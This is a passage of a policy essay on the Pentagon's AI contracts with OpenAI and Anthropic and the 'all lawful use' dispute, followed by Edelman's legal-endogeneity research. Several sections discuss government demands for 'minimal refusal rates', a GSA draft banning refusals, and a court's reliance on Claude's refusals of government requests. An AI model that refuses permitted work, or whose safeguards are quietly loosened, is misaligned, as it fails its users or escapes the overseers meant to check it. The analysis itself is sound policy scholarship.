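Who would win a dispute depends on whether the contract gives OpenAI's control of the safety stack priority over the general permission for all lawful uses. OpenAI says it has this control, but the contract language it published does not mention the safety stack, the cloud or the staff. If the deal is one of the flexible agreements that Tillipman describes, the government's purchasing rules will not supply a missing term or a procedure for disputes. OpenAI's post mentions only a planned working group of AI labs, cloud providers and department officials, which OpenAI calls a forum for "ongoing dialogue".

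OpenAI's right to end the contract would not solve this problem either. OpenAI says that it could terminate "if the counterparty violates the terms", but a lawful use that the contract permits does not violate them. The technical block may be OpenAI's only way to stop such a use.

### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

The department has tried to weaken this layer at least once. The contract document that its lawyer first confirmed as final and then disowned was a version of amendment P00003 to the 2025 prototype agreement. The Intercept reports that it required OpenAI to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models for national security uses that "have minimal refusal rates".

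Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, thinks the phrase probably means "little or no safeguards". It could also mean something milder, since the public version of ChatGPT refuses to help prioritise targets for drone strikes and a military customer would naturally want a model that does not refuse its routine work. The definition also covers only the model, not the classifiers around it, so OpenAI could in theory have put a compliant model behind strict filters. Even so, a supplier obliged to keep refusals "minimal" would struggle to justify any particular refusal to its customer.

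It is still unclear how this version was released. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. Another document that both parties signed on February 6 indicates that OpenAI agreed then to an expanded P00003, but the parties may have changed the wording before they signed, as OpenAI says they did. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, suggested that there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing". He offered to explain the error and then stopped replying.

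The denials are probably true, because OpenAI and the department both made specific statements about the wording, and the right document would show if either statement was false. The Justice Department's lawyer promised to hand over that document but gave no date, and it does not seem to have been released since.

Even if the denials are true, they do not show how readily the military's models refuse requests. A department spokesman said that the phrase "minimal refusal rates" does not appear in any active contract with OpenAI, but a contract could use other wording to similar effect. The February 27 amendment for classified networks has the same heading about refining "OpenAI Mission Models", and the government blacked out all the text beneath it. OpenAI could also keep its public promise not to supply "non-safety trained" models and still supply one that it had trained to refuse less.

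### The clause for civilian agencies

A civilian agency went further and drafted a ban on many refusals. On March 6, the General Services Administration (GSA) released a draft clause for AI contracts, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It would have required vendors to grant the government an irrevocable licence, for the length of the contract, to use their systems "for any lawful Government purpose". A system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". The clause would also have overridden any conflicting vendor terms. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* describes this as a reversal of a decade of GSA efforts to accommodate commercial software terms.

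The draft did not require vendors to retrain a model or alter its weights, the numbers that training produces. Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) takes this to mean that GSA was targeting filters and other guardrails that act when someone uses the model, more than the underlying model's behaviour. Under such a clause, the classifiers in the Denver example could not have blocked the search unless a law required it, though the model might still have refused because of its training.

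The draft's "eyes off" rules would also have restricted the human reviewers. A vendor's staff could have looked at government data only when strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to an incident, and the government could have seen a log of each access. The vendor would have found it hard to justify routine checks for red-line violations. The parties to an individual order could have agreed to change the licence, the ban on refusals and the "eyes off" rules, so a vendor with enough bargaining power might have avoided all three.

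GSA revised its proposed clause in response to strong objections from industry. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) explains that the revised draft of June 17 removed both the "any lawful" licence and the ban on refusals. The new licence covered only the purposes set out in each contract or order, and only the commercially available features needed to fulfil it. The revised draft kept limits on human access to government data.

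GSA issued the final clause at the end of September as a "class deviation", a policy that an agency can apply before completing formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use it immediately, and it took effect on October 19. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reviews the changes since June and does not report that either provision returned, so GSA appears to have dropped the March demands for good. The final clause does override a vendor's conflicting policies, as the law firm Wiley notes in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. But a policy of refusing certain requests conflicts with the clause only if the clause requires the model to answer them.

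One sentence in the final text could cause trouble here, because it requires vendors to use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model "to respond to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". Read literally, that is a mild duty to answer. The March draft used almost the same words only to require truthful answers, so this duty may be an accident of drafting. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology raised a different worry about this part of the clause, which also requires "objectivity". He said it leaves officials "a little bit of room" to pressure a vendor for political ends (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

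Other parts of the final clause imply that the government wants safeguards. A vendor must tell the government within seven days about a material change that weakens its model's guardrails. An agency that dislikes a model's refusals can suspend use of the model at any time under the clause.

OpenAI's classified agreement is with the Department of War, so GSA's clause does not govern it. But the March draft shows what a government buyer writes when it wants a duty to answer. OpenAI's published text has no such sentence, which supports OpenAI's side of the argument about the Denver search.

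### What the contract would have to contain

OpenAI's safeguards may already be stopping lawful uses that the company dislikes. Outsiders could count on that only if the contract allowed OpenAI to block lawful uses without being in breach, and if this term overrode the permission for "all lawful purposes". Otherwise the department could treat each block as a failure to deliver what it paid for.

OpenAI would also need a right to keep and review records of use, because a classifier that handles each request separately will miss a task that someone has split across several requests. A cloud-only limit would need a definition of "cloud", and it would restrict weapons use more if the contract also barred the model from choosing targets without a human decision. The redacted and unpublished parts of the agreement may contain some of these terms.

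Full discretion also has a drawback, because it lets OpenAI loosen its safeguards as freely as it tightens them. The company could retire a classifier at the department's request without the public finding out. A contractual duty to keep the safeguards in place would prevent this only if someone enforced it, and the department, as the other party to the contract, is unlikely to complain that a model refuses too few requests. The duty would probably need an outside enforcer, such as an independent auditor with a security clearance, and OpenAI's post does not mention one.

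## The government's case that the law should be the only limit

If OpenAI's technical safeguards work as the company describes, they can block a use that the law allows. The Department of War thinks no supplier should have that power. Its officials want a clause that adds nothing to the law, because they think the government should set any further limits.

### Who should decide what the military may do

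When Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation on February 27, he accused the company of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He wrote that the fate of the armed forces belonged to the president and the American people, not to "unelected tech executives". Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, made the same argument in April. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* (2026) quotes him as writing that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company".

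Outside the government, the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank founded by former Trump administration officials, has made the case most fully. O'Neill (2026), in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, argues that a company cannot sell itself as indispensable to the nation's defence and then decide when the nation may use its technology. She calls this arrangement a "private permission structure".

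A serious argument for making the law the only limit is that the public can hold the government accountable. Voters can remove a president who spies on them, Congress can outlaw a practice or refuse to fund it, and courts can stop illegal practices. The public has no comparable power over the chief executive of an AI company, who can rewrite a usage policy without a vote or a hearing.

Suppose the owner of a leading AI company opposes any American defence of Taiwan and bars the military from using the company's model to plan one. Many people who welcome Anthropic's two restrictions would be alarmed by this one, but both companies would be using the same power to limit how the military uses their models. Anyone who defends supplier limits therefore has to defend that power even when people they disagree with hold it.

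The department's whole position has little independent support. AFPI filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the Washington appeal, while Rozenshtein, 149 former judges and a group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers were among those who filed for Anthropic. But the briefs for Anthropic opposed the company's exclusion, and someone could think the department was wrong to punish a company for refusing the clause while still agreeing that it was right to want one.

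Tillipman agrees with the department's premise but not its conclusion. She writes that agreements between the government and individual vendors were never designed to provide the accountability and public deliberation that statutes do. But she applies this criticism to the department too, because it is also settling these questions by contract, and she wants Congress and the courts to answer them.

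Her point shows that the democratic argument is weakest when a use is lawful only because Congress has never dealt with it, or because the department wrote the relevant rule itself. The argument works best when Congress has considered a practice and chosen to allow it. In a U.S. Senate (2026) letter to AI companies on March 25, Mark Warner and five other Democratic senators wrote that Congress is ultimately responsible for binding rules, but that suppliers could reasonably insist on safeguards in the meantime. Congress could still overrule the suppliers by passing a law forbidding such restrictions in military contracts.

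### Michael's memorandum and the danger of uncertainty

Emil Michael, who negotiated with Amodei for the department, explained the designation in a four-page memorandum dated March 2. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quotes the memorandum's central passage. Michael wrote that Anthropic had begun as a "potentially manageable" business problem and become an unacceptable threat during the talks. He wrote that the risk rose when the company insisted on terms that would "constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law", and rose again when it asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He also complained that the company had become hostile in the press, and that its leaders had questioned the use of Claude during active military operations.

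Michael objects to any terms that add constraints beyond the law, whatever they restrict. The security argument for this position is that officers need to know what their tools will do. For example, a headquarters might rely on a model to sort radar reports and propose responses to incoming drones. If the model refuses a step, or the company disputes it, the officers lose minutes they had counted on. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, adds that a vendor that can withhold access or set conditions on it creates this risk even if it does not intend sabotage.

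The evidence that Anthropic wanted an approval role is thin. In a declaration of March 24, Michael traced the phrase to a meeting on December 4, 2025, where he said Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its red lines. Having to make that call during a fight could be disastrous, but Michael was describing an offer to relax a ban. If Anthropic had allowed no exceptions, the officers would have known before the operation that they needed another tool. The court found no evidence that the company had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. Anthropic said that its two exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas" and that operational decisions were the military's job.

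So the argument from uncertainty is strong against vague limits and case-by-case permission, but much weaker against a clear ban that everyone knows in advance. The government's best answer is that clear bans are hard to write. Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues report in *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* that defence officials think military operations take place in grey zones. One example is a ship's gun that shoots down missiles faster than a sailor could approve each shot. If a contract banned "fully autonomous weapons" without defining them, the crew wouldn't know whether the ban covered the gun.

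Michael's complaint about questions during an operation is also hard to assess. In a March 17 declaration, he said it referred to a comment that an unnamed Anthropic executive made to one of the department's software vendors. The record does not show whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the task, that the task was lawful, or that it was right. Before the designation, Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to the use.

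Michael also warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a battle. The company responded with unrebutted evidence that it cannot access a model once the department has deployed it. The remaining concern is the refusals that Anthropic trains into a model before delivery. The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) relied partly on these refusals in ruling for the department, noting that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The department and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it, partly with prompts that imitate real work. These tests should reveal many refusals in advance, though they cannot cover every request.

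If the department is worried about uncertainty, OpenAI's deal should trouble it more than Anthropic's did. OpenAI runs classifiers that it says it can update at its own discretion, so a request that works one day might fail the next. Tillipman notes this irony in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026). But she has also written that the department accepted OpenAI's wording because it removed the risk of a supplier disabling the tool during an operation. These observations could both be right if an unpublished term prevents OpenAI from using its technical control to block a lawful operation.

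### The checks the military already has

Defence officials also argue that supplier limits are unnecessary. According to Dorsey and colleagues, they hold that existing law already governs military operations and that a company should not override a finding that a use is lawful. The armed forces have their own lawyers, legal reviews of new weapons, and testing requirements. A company that sees only parts of a secret operation is poorly placed to second-guess these checks.

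This argument depends on how well those checks work, and the Department of War's own AI strategy casts doubt on them. In the January memorandum, Hegseth listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where the department must eliminate "blockers". He wanted new models in use within 30 days of their public release, and wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memorandum cannot waive a statute, and faster testing is not necessarily worse, but the strategy still weakens the claim that outsiders can safely rely on internal review. Warner and his colleagues complained that the strategy did not address governance. They also wrote that the department had routinely sidelined military lawyers during its lethal operations in Latin America.

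Amodei gave a different reply, based more on knowledge than on authority. He told Michael in January that Anthropic had based its proposals on its understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and was not second-guessing how the department runs operations. An elected government has the right to decide whether to fly a plane in a storm, but that right doesn't make the plane safe, and the manufacturer may know more about the wings.

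This reply works better for the limit on weapons than for the one on surveillance. Whether Claude is reliable enough to choose targets alone is an engineering question that tests could settle. Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than a user intended, but its larger objection was to surveillance that the law permits. That objection is a political judgement, and the democratic argument applies fully to it. Even on weapons, the government could say that a manufacturer's expertise entitles it to warn the customer, who may then choose to take the risk.

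### If the uses are illegal, what would a ban cost?

The department defended its freedom to do anything lawful, but it also reassured the public about how it would use AI. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the department said it did not intend to use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to OpenAI, the department also considers mass domestic surveillance illegal.

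This claim is separate from the argument about authority, and the two are somewhat hard to reconcile. If the law already forbids a use, a contract that explicitly forbids it removes no lawful option. Yet the department gave up a supplier rather than accept two such bans, even though Hegseth had credited the supplier's model with "exquisite capabilities."

Department policy provides a way to approve autonomous weapons, so the department's reassurance about them described its intentions, not the law. Those intentions could change, and a ban would have removed an option that the department might want later.

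Surveillance is harder to explain. The department and Anthropic may have meant different things by the word. The department reportedly insisted on keeping the lawful analysis of purchased data, so a ban broad enough to cover that analysis would have constrained the department in practice. But in that case, the reassurance did not cover everything Anthropic was worried about.

Even a ban that matched the law exactly would leave the department with less control over how the law is interpreted. Suppose its lawyers approve a surveillance programme that the supplier's lawyers consider illegal. A contract that explicitly banned illegal surveillance would give the supplier firmer ground to call the programme a breach and threaten to withdraw. In Tillipman's view, the main difference between the two companies' approaches is that Anthropic reportedly sought limits it could enforce itself, while OpenAI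 accepted limits that the government interprets.

Her reading fits what the department did. It accepted OpenAI's wording, which names both uses, and was still negotiating with Anthropic after the designation. On March 4, a day after Hegseth signed the formal determination, Michael emailed Amodei about draft contract language and wrote that "we are very close here". He probably would not have written this if the department refused to name the two uses in any form.

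The department's two claims are therefore consistent if "illegal" means illegal as the government reads the law. But the reassurance is then worth less to the public, because part of the fear is that the government will read the law in its own favor.

### Ordinary licence limits and the right to walk away

Hegseth wrote as though a supplier that restricts the military were doing something unheard of. Tillipman replies that contractors restrict the government's use of their products "all the time". What they can insist on depends largely on how the government buys:

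| Route | Where the limits on use come from |
|---|---|
| Ordinary commercial purchase | The vendor's standard terms, unless it agrees to wider rights, often for more money |
| AI features added to existing office software | The agreement for the underlying software |
| Order from a government-wide schedule | Terms that the General Services Administration has already negotiated, which the ordering agency can seldom change |
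| Fully negotiated procurement | Terms tailored to the agency, at the price of a slower process |
| "Other transaction" agreement | Whatever the two sides agree |

The comparison shows that limits on government use are legally normal, but it does not fully answer the democratic argument, because many ordinary limits protect a seller's business. A ban on autonomous weapons restricts military policy, unlike a licence that caps the number of users or forbids copying the software. Anthropic also had no commercial default in its favour, because its 2025 award was an "other transaction", and the department was free to bargain for the removal of the company's restrictions.

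AFPI accepts that a supplier may refuse to deal with the government at all. Thayer writes that a company "may criticize the government and decline its business", but may not become embedded in military systems while keeping a "private veto over lawful operations". A group of Anthropic's supporters, quoted by the Society for the Rule of Law, describe the same freedom when they say that a company may configure its products as it sees fit and the department may refuse them. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one.

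"Veto" seems too strong a word if either side can walk away. A company that will not sell its model for some purpose leaves the government free to pursue that purpose with another model, or without one. The word fit better in February 2026, when Claude was the only AI model on several classified systems. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders depended on it so heavily that, if Anthropic told them to stop, the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready. But that problem came from relying on one supplier, and the department has since dealt with it by bringing in others. The government would face a veto again only if all the capable suppliers insisted on the same limit.

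Hegseth's threats in February also leave companies less free to decline the government's business than Thayer implies, since a company that declines risks compulsion or exclusion. Tillipman expects other companies to respond by accepting whatever terms the government demands, including terms that serve it badly.

### When the government is the problem

The democratic argument depends on the government obeying its own law and answering to its people. In *AI and the Dangerous Fiction of ‘All Lawful Use’*, Dunstan Allison-Hope and Iain Levine (2026), two consultants on human rights and business, grant that the standard looks reasonable at first, since governments exist to serve the public and companies to serve shareholders. But they object that national law can fall short of international human rights standards, that governments can disregard their own law, and that the standard works badly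 once other governments demand it too.

As evidence of disregard for the law, they cite statements by Trump and Hegseth and the dismantling of the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, a Pentagon office that worked on reducing civilian casualties. This is a good reason to distrust a promise of lawful use, but a weaker reason for stricter contract terms, because a government willing to break a statute would probably break a contract too. A supplier dealing with such a government would need a technical block or the ability to withdraw.

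Their objection about other countries is more damaging. Suppose an AI company has accepted the US government's position that legality is enough. Another country's interior ministry then asks for the same clause, and the law there allows the police to track members of a religious minority. The company could answer that it defers only to governments that answer to their voters, which is consistent with AFPI's reasoning. But its unelected executives would then have to decide which governments qualify, and the clause was supposed to prevent them from making that kind of political judgement.

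Within the United States, the argument is also somewhat weaker away from the battlefield. When a welfare office or a tax agency has a request refused, the refusal will seldom lead to deaths. When the General Services Administration proposed the same standard for civilian agencies, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that lawful uses may still violate public norms on privacy and policing (MacKenzie, *ARI warns GSA*).

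### Human rights standards as an alternative

Allison-Hope and Levine would replace "all lawful use" with international human rights standards, which they consider more stable than a company's own ethics. They rely on the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which ask companies to "seek ways to honor the principles of internationally recognized human rights" when local requirements conflict with them. A company that cannot comply fully should respect those principles as far as circumstances allow and show what it has done.

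Before a sale, a company would investigate whether it could reasonably foresee harm to people's rights. For example, an analyst might want the home address of everyone at a protest in Denver. The search may be lawful, but it threatens the protesters' privacy and freedom to assemble. The company would then have to act, perhaps by prohibiting such searches in the contract, training the model to refuse them, or declining the sale. Any of these steps could stop a lawful use, so this approach can add a limit beyond the law, which an all-lawful-uses clause cannot.

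When a company cites human rights treaties, it also partly answers the complaint about private morality. Governments negotiated the main treaties, and the United States has ratified several of them, so they are a more public standard than a founder's personal moral views.

But the standards are less precise than a contract needs. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, for example, forbids "arbitrary" interference with privacy, and lawyers could argue for years over whether buying location records in bulk is arbitrary. The duty to respect rights as far as circumstances allow leaves a company wide discretion, especially if it stands to lose a large contract. There is even less to cite on autonomous weapons. Dorsey and colleagues describe almost a decade of UN talks in which states have still not fully agreed on definitions or on whether they need binding rules.

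Enforcement is even weaker, because the Guiding Principles are not a treaty and no court can order a company to follow them. A customer that rejects the principles can look for a supplier that also rejects them.

A company could reduce the vagueness by using human rights standards to decide what to prohibit, and then writing each prohibition into the contract in specific terms. To prevent a search like the one in Denver, for instance, the contract could ban using the model to identify people from their attendance at a protest. But the department has already refused to accept this kind of term from Anthropic.

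## The case that organisations shape what counts as lawful

Lauren Edelman, a professor of law and sociology at the University of California, Berkeley, spent more than 25 years studying how American employers responded to the civil rights laws of the 1960s. She concluded that employers had supplied much of the practical content of those laws, and that judges had then accepted it. She called this process legal endogeneity, because part of a law's meaning comes from within the field it regulates. Her findings cast doubt on the government's assumption that the law comes from outside the organisations that have to obey it, with Congress and the courts setting limits that the department and its suppliers stay within.

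Her evidence concerns hiring, promotion and harassment, which are very different from classified military networks. But it bears on any promise to do only what is lawful, because what such a promise forbids changes if the meaning of "lawful" changes.

### From a vague statute to a company procedure

Edelman set out the whole theory in her book *Working Law* (2016). Waldman's *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020) explains the theory stage by stage, then applies it to data privacy.

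The process starts with a vague law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate on grounds such as race and sex, but it does not define discrimination or give courts a test for recognising it. So employers have to work out what the ban means for their job advertisements, pay scales and promotion panels.

Human resources staff and company lawyers do most of the interpreting of the law. Edelman found that they treated it mainly as a risk of lawsuits and aimed to reduce that risk, which is not the same as reducing discrimination. This emphasis also helped them personally, since executives who fear a lawsuit are more likely to give them a say in important decisions.

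These professionals then created policies, offices and procedures that signal compliance, whether or not they change what the organisation does. Edelman called these symbolic structures. Many resemble parts of the legal system. An anti-discrimination policy reads like a statute, and an internal hearing looks like a trial. The structures spread quickly between companies because the professionals shared them with colleagues elsewhere. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) describes how social media platforms have copied the same forms, including appeals and a court-like board.

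Measures that are "symbolic" in this sense can still be useful. A fair hearing can give a mistreated employee redress, and a policy that managers take seriously can change how they behave. But a company can also write a policy and never enforce it, appoint a diversity officer with no power, or hold hearings that reject every complaint. An outsider who sees only that the policy, the officer and the hearings exist will struggle to tell whether they work.

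Inside the company, managers' aims start to replace the aims of the law, a process Edelman calls managerialisation. Suppose a warehouse worker believes her supervisor gives the better shifts to men. She goes to the diversity officer, who asks for proof and passes the complaint to an internal review team, and the company's lawyers get involved. She has few of the protections a court would give her, and everyone who decides what the law requires works for her employer. They may sincerely conclude that she and her supervisor communicate badly, and send them both on a course. The company has then dealt with a management problem without anyone deciding whether the company broke the law.

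Some employees give up at this point. Others never complain, because they conclude from the procedure that the company treats people fairly. If the warehouse worker does sue, the company's lawyers will cite the procedure in its defence, and much of the argument in court may be about the procedure rather than the shifts.

The final stage takes place in the courts. Judges begin by mentioning that an employer has such structures. Over time they treat the structures as evidence on whether discrimination occurred. Eventually some judges accept the mere presence of a structure as enough to show that the employer did not discriminate, without asking whether it works. Edelman called this judicial deference. (Courts' deference to the president on national security is a different thing.)

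Waldman gives several reasons why judges come to do this: they like shortcuts, earlier decisions had suggested that such structures would help an employer's case, and lawyers on both sides increasingly discuss these structures in their briefs. Once judges give credit for a structure, employers have a solid legal reason to adopt it, which reinforces the process.

### How grievance procedures became a defence to harassment claims

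The civil rights laws of the 1960s left employers very unsure whether their old management practices were still legal. The laws did not require grievance procedures, which are internal processes for hearing employees' complaints, but these procedures spread widely among non-union employers over the next two decades.

Edelman (1990), in *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance*, argues that the civil rights mandates had made arbitrary management look illegitimate. She found that the procedures spread faster among organisations that were close to the public sphere, were large, or had a separate personnel department. The effect of size is weak evidence for her explanation, because large employers also have more disputes to settle. Closeness to the public sphere is stronger evidence, because it should matter much less if employers only wanted efficiency.

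Personnel specialists also told employers that a grievance procedure would protect them in court. In *The Endogeneity of Legal Regulation* (1999), Edelman, Christopher Uggen and Howard Erlanger call this a "rational myth", a plausible story about how to satisfy the law, which the personnel profession promoted before the courts had done much to support it. Employers followed the advice, and the courts later accepted grievance procedures as protection.

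The Supreme Court addressed this question in 1986, in *Meritor Savings Bank v. Vinson*. Mechelle Vinson, who worked at the bank, said that her supervisor had sexually harassed her for years. The bank replied that it had a policy against discrimination and a grievance procedure that she had never used. The Court held that these facts alone did not protect the bank, partly because the procedure apparently required her to complain first to the supervisor she was accusing. But it added that the bank's argument would have been stronger if its procedures had been "better calculated to encourage victims of harassment to come forward". A lawyer could use that remark to advise employers on how to design their grievance procedures.

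In June 1998, the Court turned the remark into a rule. It decided *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth* on the same day, and both cases concerned harassment by supervisors. If the harassment does not lead to a formal step such as dismissal or demotion, the employer can now avoid liability by proving two things:

1. It took reasonable care to prevent harassment and to correct it promptly.
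2. The employee unreasonably failed to use the opportunities that the employer provided, or to avoid harm in some other way.

The obvious way for an employer to prove the first point is to show that it has a written policy and a complaint procedure, and an employee's failure to complain may prove the second. Suppose the warehouse worker's supervisor makes sexual remarks to her for a year, and she tells nobody because she expects human resources to take his side. If the company has a sound procedure and the court finds her silence unreasonable, she can lose her case even if the judge believes everything she says about the supervisor.

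Within 35 years of the Civil Rights Act, a device the statute never mentioned had become part of the test for employer liability. The Court wrote that test, but based it on what employers had already created.

A more favourable reading of the same history is that the justices may have wanted employers to prevent harassment and adopted the employers' invention to reward them for doing so. The justices also asked whether the structures worked. Beth Ann Faragher was a lifeguard for Boca Raton, which had a policy against sexual harassment but had never distributed it to the staff at the beach. The Court refused to let the city use the defence.

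Waldman is less charitable, saying the cases gave employers a "process-oriented escape hatch" from a law against harassment. Who is right depends largely on what ordinary judges do when an employer shows them a policy. The defence may well encourage prevention if judges ask whether employees knew about the policy and trusted it, but Edelman is right if they only check that it exists.

### What judges did in 1,024 opinions

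Edelman, Krieger, Eliason and colleagues (2011), in *When Organizations Rule*, tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. They distinguished three ways a judge might treat an employer's structures, which they called reference, relevance and deference.

Suppose a woman says that her employer passed her over for promotion because of her sex. A judge who only mentions that the employer has an equal opportunity office has referred to the structure. If the judge treats the office as a fact that helps decide whether the employer discriminated, the structure has become relevant. This can be proper, because the judge may look into the office's record and find that it often overrules managers, or that it never does. A judge who infers from the office's existence that the employer did not discriminate, without examining what the office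 does, has deferred to the structure.

The researchers found that the process they call legal endogeneity had increased over the period. They also found that judges were most likely to defer when the plaintiff lacked clout, and when the legal theory behind the claim required them to rule on something about the employer that nobody could observe.

An employer's motive, for example, cannot be observed. The woman in the promotion case is asking the judge to decide what her managers were thinking, and an equal opportunity office gives the judge something visible to reason from. The office would matter less if she were challenging a strength test that most women fail, because both sides could count who passed.

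Krieger, Best and Edelman used the same data in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (2015) and found that employers were much more likely to win when judges relied uncritically on the presence of structures.

That result fits the theory, but it does not show that deference decided the cases. Employers with elaborate procedures may win more often because they discriminate less. A judge who already thinks a claim is weak may cite the company's policy as one more reason to reject it. The researchers used regression, which can adjust only for the case features they recorded, not for evidence that persuaded the judge but does not appear in the opinion.

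The sample is also limited to disputes that produced a written opinion, and most workplace complaints end long before that. It stops in 1999, about a year and a half after *Faragher* and *Ellerth*, so it cannot show how judges have applied the defence since then. The two articles share their data with a third, so their agreement is not an independent replication.

Even so, the 2011 study is the strongest evidence for the theory's last stage. The researchers sampled court opinions at random over 35 years, so their trend doesn't depend on anyone's choice of examples, as it would if a critic of the courts had picked out a few dozen bad opinions.

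### Paper trails in privacy law

If legal endogeneity is a general process, it should appear in other fields where the law is vague and companies employ people to interpret it. Waldman, a law professor, looked for it in data privacy. He interviewed privacy officers, lawyers, engineers and compliance software vendors, attended their conferences and webinars, and read their trade journals.

Waldman found many vague legal requirements. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to protect privacy "by design and by default", and the official guidance adds little about what that means in practice. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has faulted companies for failing to give consumers "adequate" notice of how they use data, but it has never defined adequacy. Some scholars argue that the commission's settlements together gradually clarify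 the requirement. But Waldman points out that the commission averages only about ten privacy cases a year, so companies can act on their own reading for a long time before an official corrects it.

The people interpreting the law often focused on harm to the company rather than harm to consumers. Under the GDPR, companies are supposed to consider the risk that data processing poses to individuals, and everyone Waldman interviewed about this understood that. But a deputy general counsel told him that many programmes he had seen were based more on organisational risks, "like the risk of a fine or lawsuits". An impact assessment, which should identify threats to people's privacy and ways to reduce them, can then become a document that the company keeps in case a regulator asks for it.

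Waldman acknowledges that this emphasis has a practical benefit. A GDPR fine can reach 4 per cent of a company's global revenue, and the threat of one gets the attention of executives who might otherwise see privacy as an obstacle to profit. But once the company's own legal risk is low, it has little reason to do more to protect privacy, even if its customers' privacy is still at risk.

Waldman's interviewees described how reviews turned into box-ticking. A former Google employee recalled a manager saying that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead". Another, a former engineer, said that nobody wanted to stop creativity. Similarly, many laws require companies to post privacy policies, but companies can comply without informing anyone, because nobody can realistically read them all. One researcher estimated that a person would need 244 hours a year to read the policy of every website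 she visited.

Even outside checks could become symbolic. When the FTC settles a case, it often requires the company to have an independent expert assess it about every two years. Waldman contrasts these assessments with true audits, in which the auditor examines the evidence and reaches her own conclusions. An assessment relies on the company's assertions, so a company can pass one without anybody looking closely at its systems.

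This evidence is strongest on the early stages of Edelman's process. Waldman's interviews show how vague rules become checklists inside companies, but not how common this is, because he met many of his interviewees at industry conferences or through other contacts. He describes the last stage as under way but incomplete. Some statutes and regulatory orders already treat compliance structures as evidence of compliance, and he thinks lawmakers can still reverse this.

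His later article, *Privacy, Practice, and Performance* (2022), suggests that the influence may reach legislatures as well as courts. Politically opposed states and a sharply divided Congress have proposed privacy laws built on the same model, which combines individual rights with internal compliance by companies. He finds the agreement surprising because scholars generally thought the model risky for the United States. The theory would explain the agreement if legislators learn what privacy law looks like from what companies already do. But they may have copied the GDPR or California's privacy law, as earlier scholars believed, so the agreement by itself is weak evidence for the theory.

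### Privacy officers who went beyond the law

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, two Berkeley professors, studied the same profession and judged it much more favourably. For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), they interviewed chief privacy officers whom others in the field regarded as leaders. Bamberger and Mulligan largely agreed with the many critics who considered American privacy law, as written, weak and confusing. But the officers they interviewed treated legal rules as a minimum. Several described themselves as stewards of people's data, and they wanted to respect consumers' expectations whether or not a rule required it.

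Bamberger and Mulligan credit this to pressures that arose together: the FTC's growing role, privacy advocates, the market and the press, and the rise of a privacy profession. In their account, because the law was vague, privacy officers could argue for doing more than the minimum, and outside pressure gave executives a reason to agree.

Mulligan and Bamberger then extended the research to Germany, France, Spain and the United Kingdom. *The Modern Privacy Function* puts the total at almost a hundred interviews with leading privacy officers, regulators and other professionals. Their book *Privacy on the Ground*, first published in 2015, concludes that companies managed privacy best in Germany and the United States, where regulation was more ambiguous. France and Spain had more detailed rules, and companies there tended to build compliance processes without making privacy part of how they worked.

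This complicates the theory of legal endogeneity, which traces the problem to ambiguity. Ambiguity seems to give organisations power over what a law means without determining how they use it. The people who interpret the law for a company may take a broad view of what it requires when regulators, journalists and campaigners are watching, but are more likely to settle for what protects the company without that attention. Detailed rules do not solve the problem either, because a company can satisfy the details and ignore the purpose. Edelman herself thought that vague standards became most vulnerable when judges also rewarded organisations for following a process, as they did in *Faragher*.

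The two sets of findings also conflict less than they first appear to. Bamberger and Mulligan chose recognised leaders, who were likely to care more about privacy than their peers did and to describe their work flatteringly. They tried to check these accounts. They told Daniel Solove, a privacy scholar who interviewed them about the book, that they had also questioned engineers and others in the same firms. But some of the engineers Waldman interviewed for an earlier project thought about privacy more narrowly than the privacy officers did. These engineers made decisions case by case and often put speed and efficiency first.

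Both accounts could therefore be true of the same company. Its chief privacy officer may sincerely aim to do more than the law requires while the engineers who build its products work from a checklist. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, describe a similar gap between ethics staff and product teams in AI. A court or regulator that hears mainly from the privacy officer would get too favourable a picture of the products.

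### Which structures changed anything

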